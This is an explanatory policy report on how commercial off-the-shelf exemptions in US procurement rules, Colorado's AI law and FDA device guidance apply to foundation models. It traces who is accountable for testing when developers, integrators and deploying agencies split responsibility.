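# Off-the-Shelf Exemptions and Downstream Accountability for Foundation Models

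## What off-the-shelf means, and who stands between a model and its use

An off-the-shelf product, such as an operating system or an accounting package, is one that a supplier sells on the general market and the buyer uses as sold. Purchasing and aviation rules call these products COTS, for "commercial off-the-shelf"; medical-device rules use OTS. Some oversight rules are less strict for them than for custom work, largely because other customers have already tried them, and the United States government wants its agencies to buy more of them. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal purchasing policy, and its *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026) tells agencies to report on their recent awards for non-commercial items.

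Lighter rules for off-the-shelf products are harder to apply when the product is, or contains, a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained for general use, on which firms build many different products. An accounting package does much the same job for every customer, so one customer's experience is some guide to the next one's. But a language model may draft press releases in one office and summarise medical files in another, and it can be widely sold without anyone having assessed the second use.

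### From training to a decision about a person

The developer trains the foundation model and makes it available. The integrator builds a product or system around a model or other component that it did not make. The deployer uses the finished product on real cases. An invented but ordinary example, a federal agency that decides disability benefit claims, shows how these roles connect.

The developer trains the model on a very large body of text, tests it, publishes some of the results and keeps the model on servers that it owns or rents. Customers never receive a copy. Their software sends text through an API, a programming interface that the developer controls, and gets text back. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) notes that this relationship can be minimal, with few if any checks on who the customer is or what the customer intends,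 a standard-form contract (at least for smaller clients), and a bill based on the number of calls.

A software firm, the integrator, signs up for access to the model and turns it into a product for benefits offices. It writes the standing instructions that accompany every request, links the model to stored case files, adds an interface for staff and sells subscriptions. Firms have repackaged models this way before. Cobbe and colleagues cite exam-proctoring software for universities built on Amazon's facial recognition service, and copywriting software built on OpenAI's GPT-3.

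The agency, as deployer, buys the subscription and decides which staff may use the assistant, for which claims, and whether officers must read the full file as well as the summary. One day the assistant summarizes a 300-page file in two pages and leaves out a specialist's letter. The officer refuses the claim, and the claimant, who has never heard of the developer or the integrator, gets the refusal by post.

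Each organisation in this story knew something the others needed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this split, but calls the integrator the "deployer" and the deployer the "user". Developers know their models' limitations and identified failures but not how the models will eventually be used. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the models for the settings where harm occurs. Deployers understand the use best but may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has already found.

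*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies and matches each party with the records that could hold it to account. The developer's records include evaluation reports and the model card, a short published account of a model and its test results. The firm that builds the application has logs and a record of which documents the product retrieved. The deploying organisation has its policies, role assignments and audit trails. An investigator in the benefits case might need all of these to find out whether the search missed the letter, the model ignored it, or nobody had told the officer to look.

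In practice, one organization can fill more than one role. An agency that builds its own tool on a developer's API is both integrator and deployer, and a developer that sells its own chatbot is also an integrator. Other supply chains involve more roles. According to the procurement news service PubKGroup, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause for language models in June 2026 that named four supplier roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider.

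### A component or a finished product

People use "off-the-shelf" for two different situations. In the first, a manufacturer buys a ready-made part and builds it into a regulated product, such as a commercial operating system in an infusion pump or a cockpit display. The manufacturer then stands between the part and the patient or passenger, and medical and aviation rules make it responsible for the whole product, including the parts it bought. In the second, an organisation buys a finished product and uses it directly, as an agency does with an office assistant. No manufacturer has adapted the product to the agency's work, and usually no regulator checks whether it suits that work. If a purchasing rule also excuses the agency from assessing the product, no one else is responsible for doing so.

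The same software can be in both situations at once. Amazon's facial recognition was a component for the proctoring firm and an unseen part of a finished product for the university. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts off-the-shelf software in medical devices, but in those cases a device maker has taken responsibility for the component. The precedent therefore gives little support to a buyer with no integrator to rely on.

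### What "unmodified" can mean for a model

For most software, "unmodified" means that the buyer runs the same version as everyone else. For a foundation model, it could mean unchanged weights or an unchanged configuration. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. The configuration consists of the instructions, retrieved documents, connected tools and settings that also shape the model's behaviour. Buyers routinely change the configuration without changing the weights.

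| What the buyer does | Weights | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the developer's chat product as sold | Unchanged | The developer's own |
| Adds standing instructions | Unchanged | The buyer's wording accompanies every request |
| Connects a document store | Unchanged | Answers draw on the buyer's files |
| Connects tools | Unchanged | The model can search databases, send messages or alter records |
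| Fine-tunes (trains further on its own examples) | Changed | May stay the same |

In the usual, narrow sense, a model is "unmodified" if the buyer has not changed the developer's weights. By that definition, every row but the last describes an unmodified model, including a system that can write to an agency's payment records. Researchers have run many experiments on how much such additions change a model's behaviour.

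An agency that uses a hosted model without modifying it can still end up with a different product. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that developers update weights, safety layers and instructions after release, while downstream organisations alter documents and prompts, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later.

### Two kinds of checking

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. For example, if the benefits assistant is supposed to give a page reference for every statement, a tester confirms that it does. Validation checks that the system suits its intended use. Here, officers run the assistant on already decided files and see whether any summary would have led them to the wrong decision.

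A product can pass verification but fail validation, for instance by citing a page for every statement while omitting the one letter that mattered. A supplier can do much of the verification once for all its customers, but validation depends on each customer's files, staff and decisions, which the supplier may never see. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the main federal memorandum on buying AI, points agencies towards validation by telling them to seek, where practicable, demonstrations and tests in scenarios close to the real operating environment.

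### What an exemption can remove

An exemption can remove the supplier's duty to give evidence, the buyer's duty to assess, or the public record of the use. Federal rules include an example of each.

GSA's final AI clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. It requires contractors to provide documentation and testing methods on request, Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. The requirement concerns "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order, rather than fitness for a given task. The June draft of the clause did not apply to AI embedded in common commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Under an exception of that kind, the clause would not require the supplier to provide this evidence, and the buyer could get it only by negotiating.

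The OMB purchasing memorandum requires the buying agency to identify the reasonably foreseeable uses of an AI system before purchase and judge, as far as practicable, whether any of them is "high-impact". A use is high-impact, roughly, if the system's output serves as the primary basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To apply this exemption, an agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public rather than customised for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests the next phrase would probably be exempt, while one that people buy mainly for its AI probably would not.

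Most federal agencies outside defence and intelligence must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists twenty common tasks, from sorting email to generating code, that an agency may report collectively, and these entries can be very brief. In the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, the entry for drafting documents gives the task, a "Y", the product name M365 Copilot and a range of 1 to 100 licences or users. An individual entry could also have covered the problem the AI was meant to solve, its outputs, the data behind any evaluation and whether the use involved personal information.

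Collective reporting loses little information when the use is drafting press releases, and high-impact uses do not qualify for it. An agency must enter those one by one and, once they are fully deployed, state whether it tested them beforehand, assessed their impact and set up an appeal process. The rule is weakest where it is unclear whether a use is high-impact. Summarising a lengthy report is one of the twenty listed tasks, and summarising a claimant's medical file looks much like it. If an officer reads the summary closely and only skims the file, the agency itself decides whether the summary is the "primary basis" of the decision. If it decides that the summary is not, it may list the use in a single line, and an outsider reading that line could not tell that benefit claims were involved.

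One of these rules can apply in full when another does not, because the purchasing memorandum sorts by product and the reporting guidance sorts by task. An agency that buys an assistant mainly for its AI probably has to follow the memorandum's assessment steps, yet it may still report its staff's everyday use of that assistant collectively.

### The accountability gap and the accountability horizon

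Suppose the developer and integrator leave the agency to judge whether the assistant suits benefit claims, while the agency relies on their tests and on the product's many other customers. Then nobody has assessed the assistant for that use, and this lack of assessment is the accountability gap. Even so, a court might hold the agency liable for the refused claim. Some legal scholars use the same phrase for a separate problem, harm that an autonomous system causes and that no human could have foreseen or controlled. An exemption does not create the gap by itself, because a careful agency can test a product without being required to. But it removes the rule that would have made a less careful agency test the product.

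Habit can widen the gap. A machine-learning engineer quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) said developers of AI products can come to think, "I am just using someone else's component."

Even a firm that wants to check can see only part of its supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which it cannot see the accountability horizon. A firm generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with in turn. Past that, it may not know who is involved, and even when it knows a company's name, it may not know how that company tested its model. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to the model and sees only those it added. The benefits agency may therefore be running a product under two or three layers of instructions, most of which it has never read.

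Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the organisation that uses the system. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when separately built parts interact, and so not appear until the system is in use. More disclosure would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

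Cobbe and colleagues conclude from the horizon that in many cases no organisation knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. They argue this from how hosted services and their contracts work, and do not measure it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It identifies about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents, but still describes the links between firms as sparsely documented. However, its sources leave out private deals, which the parties to those deals know about, so it is better evidence of gaps in outsiders' knowledge than in deployers' knowledge. Cobbe and colleagues' conclusion also applies more strongly to predicting failures than to finding them, since an agency with no access to the training data can still run the assistant on a few hundred old claims and count the letters it drops.

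There are four main positions on who should do that work. Supporters of exemption hold that wide commercial sale and use are enough evidence, and that the buyer of an unmodified product should not have to assess it again. Others would hold the integrator responsible for every component it builds in, whoever made it, as medical-device and aircraft rules do in different ways. A third group would place the duty on the developer because it is best able to examine the model. A fourth would divide the work, with the supplier documenting the conditions under which its safety claims hold and the integrator or deployer confirming that its own use meets them.

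## The case for exempting unmodified commercial products

Supporters of exemption point to the advantages of commercial products over custom software. An agency that orders custom software is usually its only customer, so it pays for the design, finds most of the faults itself and pays again to fix them. If the same agency buys a word processor, it gets a program that millions of people have already used, at a price held down by competition, and when the maker corrects a fault, every customer gets the correction. On this view, the agency should take the product much as a private firm would, and asking for a special version would defeat the purpose because nobody else would have tried it.

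### Buying commercial since 1994

Congress made the preference law in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which directs agencies to buy commercial products and services wherever practicable. The act also limits what agencies may demand. According to the Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), a suppliers' association, a commercial contract may contain only clauses that implement a law or executive order on commercial purchases or that match customary commercial practice. Suppose a benefits agency wants to test a chatbot on old claims for three weeks before paying. To write that into the contract, it has to identify a law or executive order that the clause implements or show that private customers customarily get the same access.

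The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 defined COTS items as a narrower class and told regulators to list laws that would not apply to them. The regulators finished in 2009, and DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2000-305, Commercially Available Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Items* (2009) sets out the argument that persuaded them, which concerned suppliers more than testing. Commenters had pointed out that government sales are usually a very small share of a COTS maker's revenue. If such a company has to trace the national origin of its components under the Buy American Act, it may decide not to sell to the government. The regulators agreed that this tracking discouraged firms from defence work, raised prices and made the latest technology harder to get. They relied on public comments rather than a count of firms that had stayed away, but the reasoning is plausible, and it applies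 at least as well to an AI developer with hundreds of millions of other users.

In response to this argument, the regulators waived only the component test and a paperwork requirement on recycled content. Neither waiver concerned whether a product worked. They kept many other rules, including the one that lets government auditors examine a contractor's records. They left rights to technical data undecided, but observed that COTS status "does not diminish the Government's need to operate and repair" what it buys.

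The current administration has pressed the older and broader preference, which also covers commercial products that a supplier modifies for an agency. In *Executive Order 14271*, Trump (2025) accused earlier administrations of evading this statutory preference by ordering custom products when commercial ones would have sufficed, which he said raised spending and kept commercial innovations out of government. A year later, OMB reported in its memo M-26-12 that more than two-thirds of federal contract spending in fiscal year 2024 went to non-commercial products and services. Some of that spending is unavoidable because products such as warships have no commercial market. But OMB also counted more than $130 billion for common services such as information technology and professional support, much of it under contracts that reimburse the contractor's costs and often leave the result undefined.

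M-26-12 requires officials to explain non-commercial purchases but not commercial ones. Washington Technology's *OMB seeks details from agencies on their commercial buying, or lack thereof* (2026) reported that agencies had until May 4, 2026 to list every non-commercial award from the previous April to September and to justify those above $10 million. A senior official must now approve any new request for a non-commercial product. The policy assumes that the commercial product will be good enough and requires evidence only from officials who think otherwise. This is sensible for office chairs, but with AI products it gives busy officials a reason to choose the purchase that needs no explanation.

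An exemption would also save time. If forty agencies buy the same chatbot and each checks that it keeps its conversations private, the fortieth agency will learn very little. Supporters are right about this kind of test, because it verifies something that is the same for every customer. Their argument is weaker for validation, which depends on each agency's own files, even though wide use may show that a product is reliable in general. Agencies could also save most of the time by sharing tests rather than skipping them. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), OMB's memo M-25-21, tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance and to streamline approvals for closely related uses.

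### Whether a hosted model is a COTS item

Under federal purchasing rules, a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) item is an item of supply that qualifies as a commercial product, sells in substantial quantities on the commercial market, and is offered to the government without modification, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Finalizes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Rule* (2025).

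Under the 2009 rule, the "substantial quantities" requirement applies to the item rather than the seller, so a small reseller with one customer can still sell a COTS product. The "without modification" condition applies at each sale. If a subcontractor sells an unmodified part to the firm above it, the part is COTS at the time of that sale, even if the firm later modifies it. An integrator could therefore buy a model as a COTS item and sell the agency a product that is not COTS.

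A popular hosted model easily meets the condition on quantities, but it may not qualify as an "item of supply". The customer never receives a copy of the model, so what it buys looks much more like a service than a supply. Three commenters asked the regulators to include services in the definition, and DoD, GSA and NASA replied that the statute did not allow it. The statute's definition of COTS refers only to the paragraph about goods, not to the later paragraphs about services, so services are "necessarily excluded".

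A hosted model is probably a commercial service and not a COTS item, but there is a case for the other reading. The paragraph about goods includes items that a seller has "leased, or licensed" to the public, and vendors commonly sell chatbots as per-user licences. The old statutory language was also confusing. The Section 809 Panel warned in its *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* that it was hard to distinguish a service that supports a commercial item from one that stands on its own, and a chatbot subscription could pass for either. DoD, GSA and NASA have since implemented a law that splits "commercial item" into "commercial product" and "commercial service", which makes it harder to treat a subscription as a product.

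As a result, an agency that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines may well have a COTS item, while an agency that rents the same weights from the developer probably does not. This is odd, because the model would drop the same specialist's letter from a claimant's file in both cases.

Government editions could also fail the condition that a product be unmodified. A developer that retrains its model to refuse fewer military requests, for example, is no longer offering the model in the same form that it sells to everyone else.

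A supplier that falls outside the COTS definition can still benefit from the separate relief for commercial services. The law firm Wiley's *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* (2026) describes a new convention in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, under which a clause does not apply to commercial products and services if the instructions for using it don't mention them. If someone drafting an AI testing clause forgets to say that it covers commercial purchases, those purchases will be exempt even though nobody decided to exempt them.

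### What the Pentagon's cybersecurity exclusion waives

The best-known COTS exemption in defence purchasing concerns the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks whether contractors protect two kinds of unclassified government information. Federal contract information is information not meant for publication that the government provides or a contractor produces under a contract. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive and comes with rules on safeguarding or sharing. A contractor with only the first kind assesses itself each year against fifteen basic practices. A contractor with the second kind must meet 110 requirements, and the programme's designers planned for outside assessors to check most of these contractors every three years. A third level adds 24 requirements for the most critical programmes.

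The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), which added CMMC to contracts, exempts awards solely for COTS items. An award that combines COTS laptops with a custom service is not exempt.

CMMC assessors examine the contractor's own computer systems, not the products it sells. A supplier of custom software could earn the highest certificate and still deliver a tool that misreads half the documents it is given. The exclusion for COTS products therefore waives only an assessment of the supplier's security, and does not imply that the Pentagon trusts those products to work. The wider list in DFARS's *212.371 Inapplicability of certain provisions and clauses* also waives no assessment of fitness for use. It names ten clauses that do not apply, or apply only in part, to COTS purchases. Six concern the security of the supplier's systems, three belong to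 a pilot scheme for employee-owned businesses, and one concerns passing information to the holders of certain cooperative agreements.

The exclusion makes sense for goods. The maker of a standard laptop never needs to see the government's files, so the security of its network matters less. A hosted model is different because everything that staff type into it goes to the supplier. If a contracting officer treated a chatbot subscription as a COTS item, the exclusion would remove the CMMC check from a supplier that sees a great deal of government information. Separate rules for cloud services might still cover that supplier. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, explains in its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that CMMC covers only contractors' own unclassified systems, so a model that runs on the department's network or on a classified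 one is outside the programme whether or not it counts as COTS.

The regime is now lighter even for suppliers that the exclusion does not help. The programme was due to enter its second phase in November 2026, but the Department of War suspended the move on July 13, according to its contracting memo (2026). Programme offices may still require contractors to assess themselves, and the underlying security standard still applies.

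### One model, four routes into an agency

OMB's memo on buying AI, M-25-22, exempts common commercial products that are widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI. The exemption does not depend on whether a product is a supply or a service, or on how many copies the maker has sold. It comes from the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law that leaves common commercial products out of its definition of an AI system.

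Suppose that one model, with the same weights throughout, reaches the benefits agency by four routes.

| Route | Widely available to the public? | Substantial non-AI purposes? | Does M-25-22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot licence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing aid in an ordinary word processor | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Tool built on the model for the agency | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Contractor's incidental use | Does not matter | Does not matter | No, under a separate exclusion |

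The chatbot is an unmodified commercial product, but M-25-22 still applies to it because AI is what the agency is paying for. The exemption therefore does not cover every unmodified commercial product, and it leaves out the one a developer is best known for. Where the memo applies, OMB requires contract terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. The agency must run its own evaluations on data that it chooses, that the vendor cannot see, and that is as close as possible to the data in real use. The vendor must provide the access and time for these evaluations or run the tests itself under the agency's close supervision. These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts extended on or after that date. They do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system.

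The exemption was written for products like word processors, and few people would want a formal evaluation of a spelling checker. But a word processor can change after purchase. Its AI may suggest the next phrase when an agency signs the contract, and two years later it may summarise a 300-page file. OMB encourages agencies to ask vendors for notice before they add AI features, but it gives that advice for contracts under M-25-22, so a buyer who relied on the exemption may have no such term. The program probably loses the exemption if staff come to use it mainly for its AI, but someone has to notice that their use has changed.

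The agency-built tool fails the first part of the test because it is customised, even if nobody has changed the model's weights. The memo's distinction matches the risk fairly well in this case, since the instructions and the connection to case files are new and no other customer has tried them.

The last route, a contractor's own use of the chatbot, is the hardest to see. Suppose the agency pays a firm to review medical evidence, and one of the firm's reviewers uses the chatbot to write a summary. If the contract neither directs nor requires this, M-25-22 treats the use as incidental and does not cover it. OMB warns agencies that vendors will increasingly use AI this way and tells them to consider when to require disclosure. Unless the agency requires it, the officer who refuses the claim may not know that a model summarised the evidence.

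### Whether an exempt product also escapes testing

The exemption in M-25-22 concerns purchasing. The duties to test an AI system and assess its impact come from M-25-21 and have a different origin. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the minimum practices for managing risk to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. That advocacy produced the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then influenced its AI memo. The Trump administration rewrote the memo but kept a set of minimum practices. These practices grew out of concern for the people whom decisions affect, whereas the commercial preference came from concern for suppliers and cost.

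M-25-21 excludes common commercial products only in its definition of "AI system". As worded, this does not exempt them from the duties that apply to "high-impact AI", a term defined by what an output is used for. The memo covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, and its list of exceptions includes neither common commercial products nor a contractor's incidental use. If an officer relies on the word processor's summary when deciding a claim, the agency should have to test that summariser just as it would test the chatbot. Vought does not state this explicitly, and an agency could point out that some of the memo's detailed steps, such as reassessment after a modification, refer to an "AI system", but that would be a weak reason to skip the test altogether.

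The two memos also differ over when a use becomes high-impact. Under M-25-22, the output must serve as "the primary basis" for a decision. But M-25-22 defers to M-25-21 for the definition, and the wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several. This looser wording makes it harder for the benefits agency to argue that a summary does not count because the officer also skimmed the file. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

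M-25-21 also lists deciding requests for federal benefits among the purposes it presumes to be high-impact. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. This would give the public more information than the one-line inventory entry. But the presumption applies only where the AI serves as a principal basis for the decision, which the official may deny, and nobody writes anything if the question never comes up.

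For a high-impact use, the agency must test before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It can do this without the source code or weights, either by querying the service and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. It must also complete an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. In addition, the agency must monitor the system, train staff, maintain human oversight and provide a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI function.

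The exemption in M-25-22 therefore appears to keep the duty to test while removing some of the means of fulfilling it. The impact assessment must summarise the data used to train the AI and that data's fitness for the purpose, and only the vendor can supply much of this. An agency buying a chatbot would have told vendors during the solicitation to provide what the assessment needs, but it may have no contractual right to ask for the same information about a word processor it bought as exempt. It could still test the word processor's summariser on old claims, which is probably the more useful part of the assessment.

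M-25-21 allows exceptions, but none depends on how commercial the product is. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Each waiver needs a new certification every year, a report to OMB and a public summary. Unlike an exemption by product type, these exceptions at least require a named official to look at the particular use. But M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and its testing and assessment duties do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

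### Thirty days to field a new model

The Pentagon has taken the argument from speed furthest. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) directed its digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists "blockers" to remove, including test and evaluation, certification and the authorisations a system needs before it can run on a military network. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute, so it can waive testing rules that rest only on department policy.

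The stated reason is that military AI is a race. The department's leaders hold that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and they do not want forces working with models that are months or years old. There is a good argument for this, since delay carries its own risks if an older, weaker model stays in use meanwhile or an adversary fields a better one. If a new model makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor, each month of testing allows mistakes that the new model would have avoided. The strategy also proposes a kind of checking after deployment, in which the department gathers operators' feedback within days and updates the system quickly.

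The objection is that a 30-day deadline undercuts the main reason for trusting commercial products, which is the record they build up as many customers find their faults over time. A model that went on sale three weeks ago has almost no record, however many customers it has. Its predecessor's record applies only to the extent that the two behave alike. Commercial use is also a poor guide to some of the planned uses. One of the strategy's projects would build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and ordinary businesses have not used chatbots for that. Operator feedback can reveal that a drafting tool is clumsy, but it is a bad way to discover that a targeting aid confuses two kinds of vehicle.

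The strategy states as a general rule that delay is the greater risk, but that must depend on the use. The rule is probably right for three million staff who might draft memos with a chatbot, since errors do little harm and a better model is worth having early. The case for the rule is much weaker for a tool that helps choose targets. A 30-day limit still permits testing for either use. A team with its test files ready could learn a lot in a week, but one that has to design its tests from scratch would probably run out of time.

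The strategy is also hard to reconcile with the claim that special terms drive suppliers away. It requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and it calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Private customers do not normally get such terms, and GSA's clause for language models adds further requirements. The government may have good reasons for these terms, but if it can ask a commercial developer to give up its usage policy, it can hardly argue that asking for test access would be too much.

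### Colorado's exemption for small deployers

Outside federal purchasing, the closest parallel to the COTS exemption was in Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The Act regulated developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. It would have excused a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees from running a risk-management programme and doing its own impact assessment. To qualify, the deployer had to use the system for the purposes the developer had disclosed, could not train the system on its own data, and had to pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had provided.

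This exemption was more careful than the federal ones in one respect, because it depended on how the deployer used the product and not just on how it was sold. A ten-person letting agency that used a tenant-screening tool would have qualified, but one that screened tenants with a general chatbot might not have if the developer had not listed screening as an intended use. Even when a small firm used a tool as intended, though, its applicants might differ from the people on whom the developer tested it. The size limit also had more to do with what a firm can afford than with the harm it can do, since a wrongly rejected applicant is no better off when the landlord is small.

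The exemption never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 act, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, just under two months before the act was due to start (Byte Back, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law is much narrower. It gives consumers notices and certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

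Lawyers disagree about whether small deployers still get special treatment. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the new law as having no carve-out for them. The legal news site LawFuel reports a conditional exemption for employers with 40 or fewer employees, but advises readers to check the threshold against the final text of the bill, which a small Colorado firm should do before relying on either account. The answer matters less than it would have under the old act. The digital-rights group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes many of the original safety and testing requirements, including for large deployers.

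## The case for making the manufacturer answer for every component: medical devices

Medical-device makers get no exemption for using commercial software, however many other customers use it. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), which updates advice first issued in 1999, states that a manufacturer using such software "generally gives up software life cycle control", meaning the power to design, test, change and withdraw the software. The manufacturer is still responsible for the device's continued safe and effective performance.

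There are good reasons to make the manufacturer, as the integrator, responsible for every component. It chose the components, knows what the device is for, and can design around a weakness or find another supplier. The company that wrote an infusion pump's operating system may not know that the pump runs on it.

The FDA is also wary of general-purpose software. Developers write operating systems for offices and homes, where people tolerate errors, and these systems include many functions that a medical device never uses but that can still introduce faults. Wide use of a component does not excuse a device maker from any of the checks. It mostly helps the maker learn about problems from other users, whose experience the FDA advises researching before adding or changing a component.

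The FDA wrote its older guidance on off-the-shelf software with operating systems and printer libraries in mind, and in it the agency only promises further advice on AI. But the FDA defines off-the-shelf software as a generally available component whose life cycle the device maker cannot fully control, and a hosted foundation model fits that definition well.

### Six questions about the component

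Suppose a firm builds an app that asks people about their chest pain, sends their answers to a hosted model and tells them whether to go to an emergency department. The FDA's guidance recommends what the firm should say about the model when it applies to market the app. The firm may satisfy the law in another way, but the recommendations reflect the minimum information the agency expects to need. They begin with six questions.

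| Question | What the maker should supply | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Name, supplier, version and patches; why it suits the device; its expected limitations | Possible if the developer offers fixed versions. The maker knows only the limitations that the developer discloses or its own tests find |
| What system does it run on? | The hardware and software for which the maker will validate it | The maker can specify its own app and settings, but the developer runs the servers |
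| How will users be kept to the right set-up? | Installation steps, training, and barriers against unapproved software | Patients install no model, but they can type anything into it |
| What does it do? | Its function in the device and every link to outside software | The maker can define the model's job, though the model can do far more than that job |
| How do you know it works? | Tests, results and a current list of bugs | The maker can test it, but no complete list of bugs exists |
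| How will you keep track of it? | Ideally, a check at start-up and a safe shutdown if the version is wrong | The maker can check the version's name but not the weights |

At start-up, a pump can check that it holds the right copy of its operating system. An app that uses a model on the developer's server has no copy to check. It can only read the version name the server returns, and its manufacturer has to trust that the developer hasn't changed the model under that name. A manufacturer that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself can do the same check as the pump and keep one version for years.

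### Risks, tests and known defects

Every maker should also assess the risks from bought-in software, add controls and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers can do this even with a hosted model, because the main hazards come from how the model is used. The app's maker can see without the developer's help that false reassurance could kill someone and that false alarms could fill emergency departments. But it cannot work out by reasoning alone how often the model will make either mistake.

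The FDA recommends that the device maker test the device with the off-the-shelf software built in, and that the test plan name the exact software and version. Results from the supplier's tests can contribute, but the maker still has to qualify the software for its particular device. A maker using a hosted model can follow the testing guidance more fully than the rest, because it can send thousands of test cases through the same interface that patients will use.

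Testing the app will take more runs than testing ordinary software, because a generative model can give different answers to the same question. If the app wrongly reassures a certain kind of patient once in every 200 runs, a tester who tries that case once will almost certainly miss the fault, and would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The defect list is harder to produce. An operating system's supplier can publish a list of faults that engineers have reproduced and intend to fix, but a model's developer can describe only types of failure, such as invented facts, and cannot list every question the model will get wrong. The app's maker could add the failures it found in its own tests, and the list would be useful but incomplete.

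If the maker lets customers run the device with several versions of the bought-in software, it should validate the device with each one. If a new version replaces the old, the FDA recommends a full regression test, which reruns the tests on the whole system to check that the change hasn't broken anything. The FDA recommends this because the maker cannot see the component's internal logic and so cannot predict which other parts a change will affect. This reason is even stronger for a model, because even its developer understands its internal logic poorly. Retesting is practical for a hosted model if the maker knows about the change and has time to run the tests.

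The FDA warned device manufacturers that a component on sale today may not exist in two years, and it expects them to plan for that. Pumps already in hospitals keep working after a supplier stops selling their operating system, but every copy of an app that relies on a hosted model loses it on the day the model's developer switches it off.

### Reviewing the supplier's methods

How much a maker must document depends on the harm a fault could do. The FDA calls for Enhanced documentation if a failure or flaw in any of the device's software functions could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, judged before the maker adds any controls. All other devices need Basic documentation. The level is set for the whole device, so the same component may need little documentation in one product and a great deal in another. In the FDA's examples, a phone-based aid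 for assessing mild concussion is Basic, and software that screens images of the retina for disease is Enhanced. The chest-pain app would almost certainly be Enhanced.

For an Enhanced device, the maker should assure the FDA that the supplier's development methods were good enough for this use. One way is to review how the supplier designed and built the software, including the development and qualification records. The maker should also show how it would keep the software working if the supplier changed or stopped supporting it. For a Basic device, the maker keeps this information in its own files, and the FDA may ask for it.

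A hosted model fits the guidance worst on design records. The closest equivalents are an account of the training data, the stages of training and the evaluations along the way, and developers treat much of this as a trade secret. Even full access would not solve everything. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for its advisers, notes that generative models often learn from datasets so large that their developers cannot know everything in them.

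The FDA's position is that the software "may not be appropriate" for the device if the maker cannot give the assurance and the risk that remains after its controls is unacceptable. Because both conditions have to hold, a maker that cannot give the assurance can still try to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level by making the device depend less on the model. In the chest-pain app, a fixed rule could send anyone who reports pain spreading to the arm straight to an emergency department, whatever the model concludes, and the model would only conduct the conversation.

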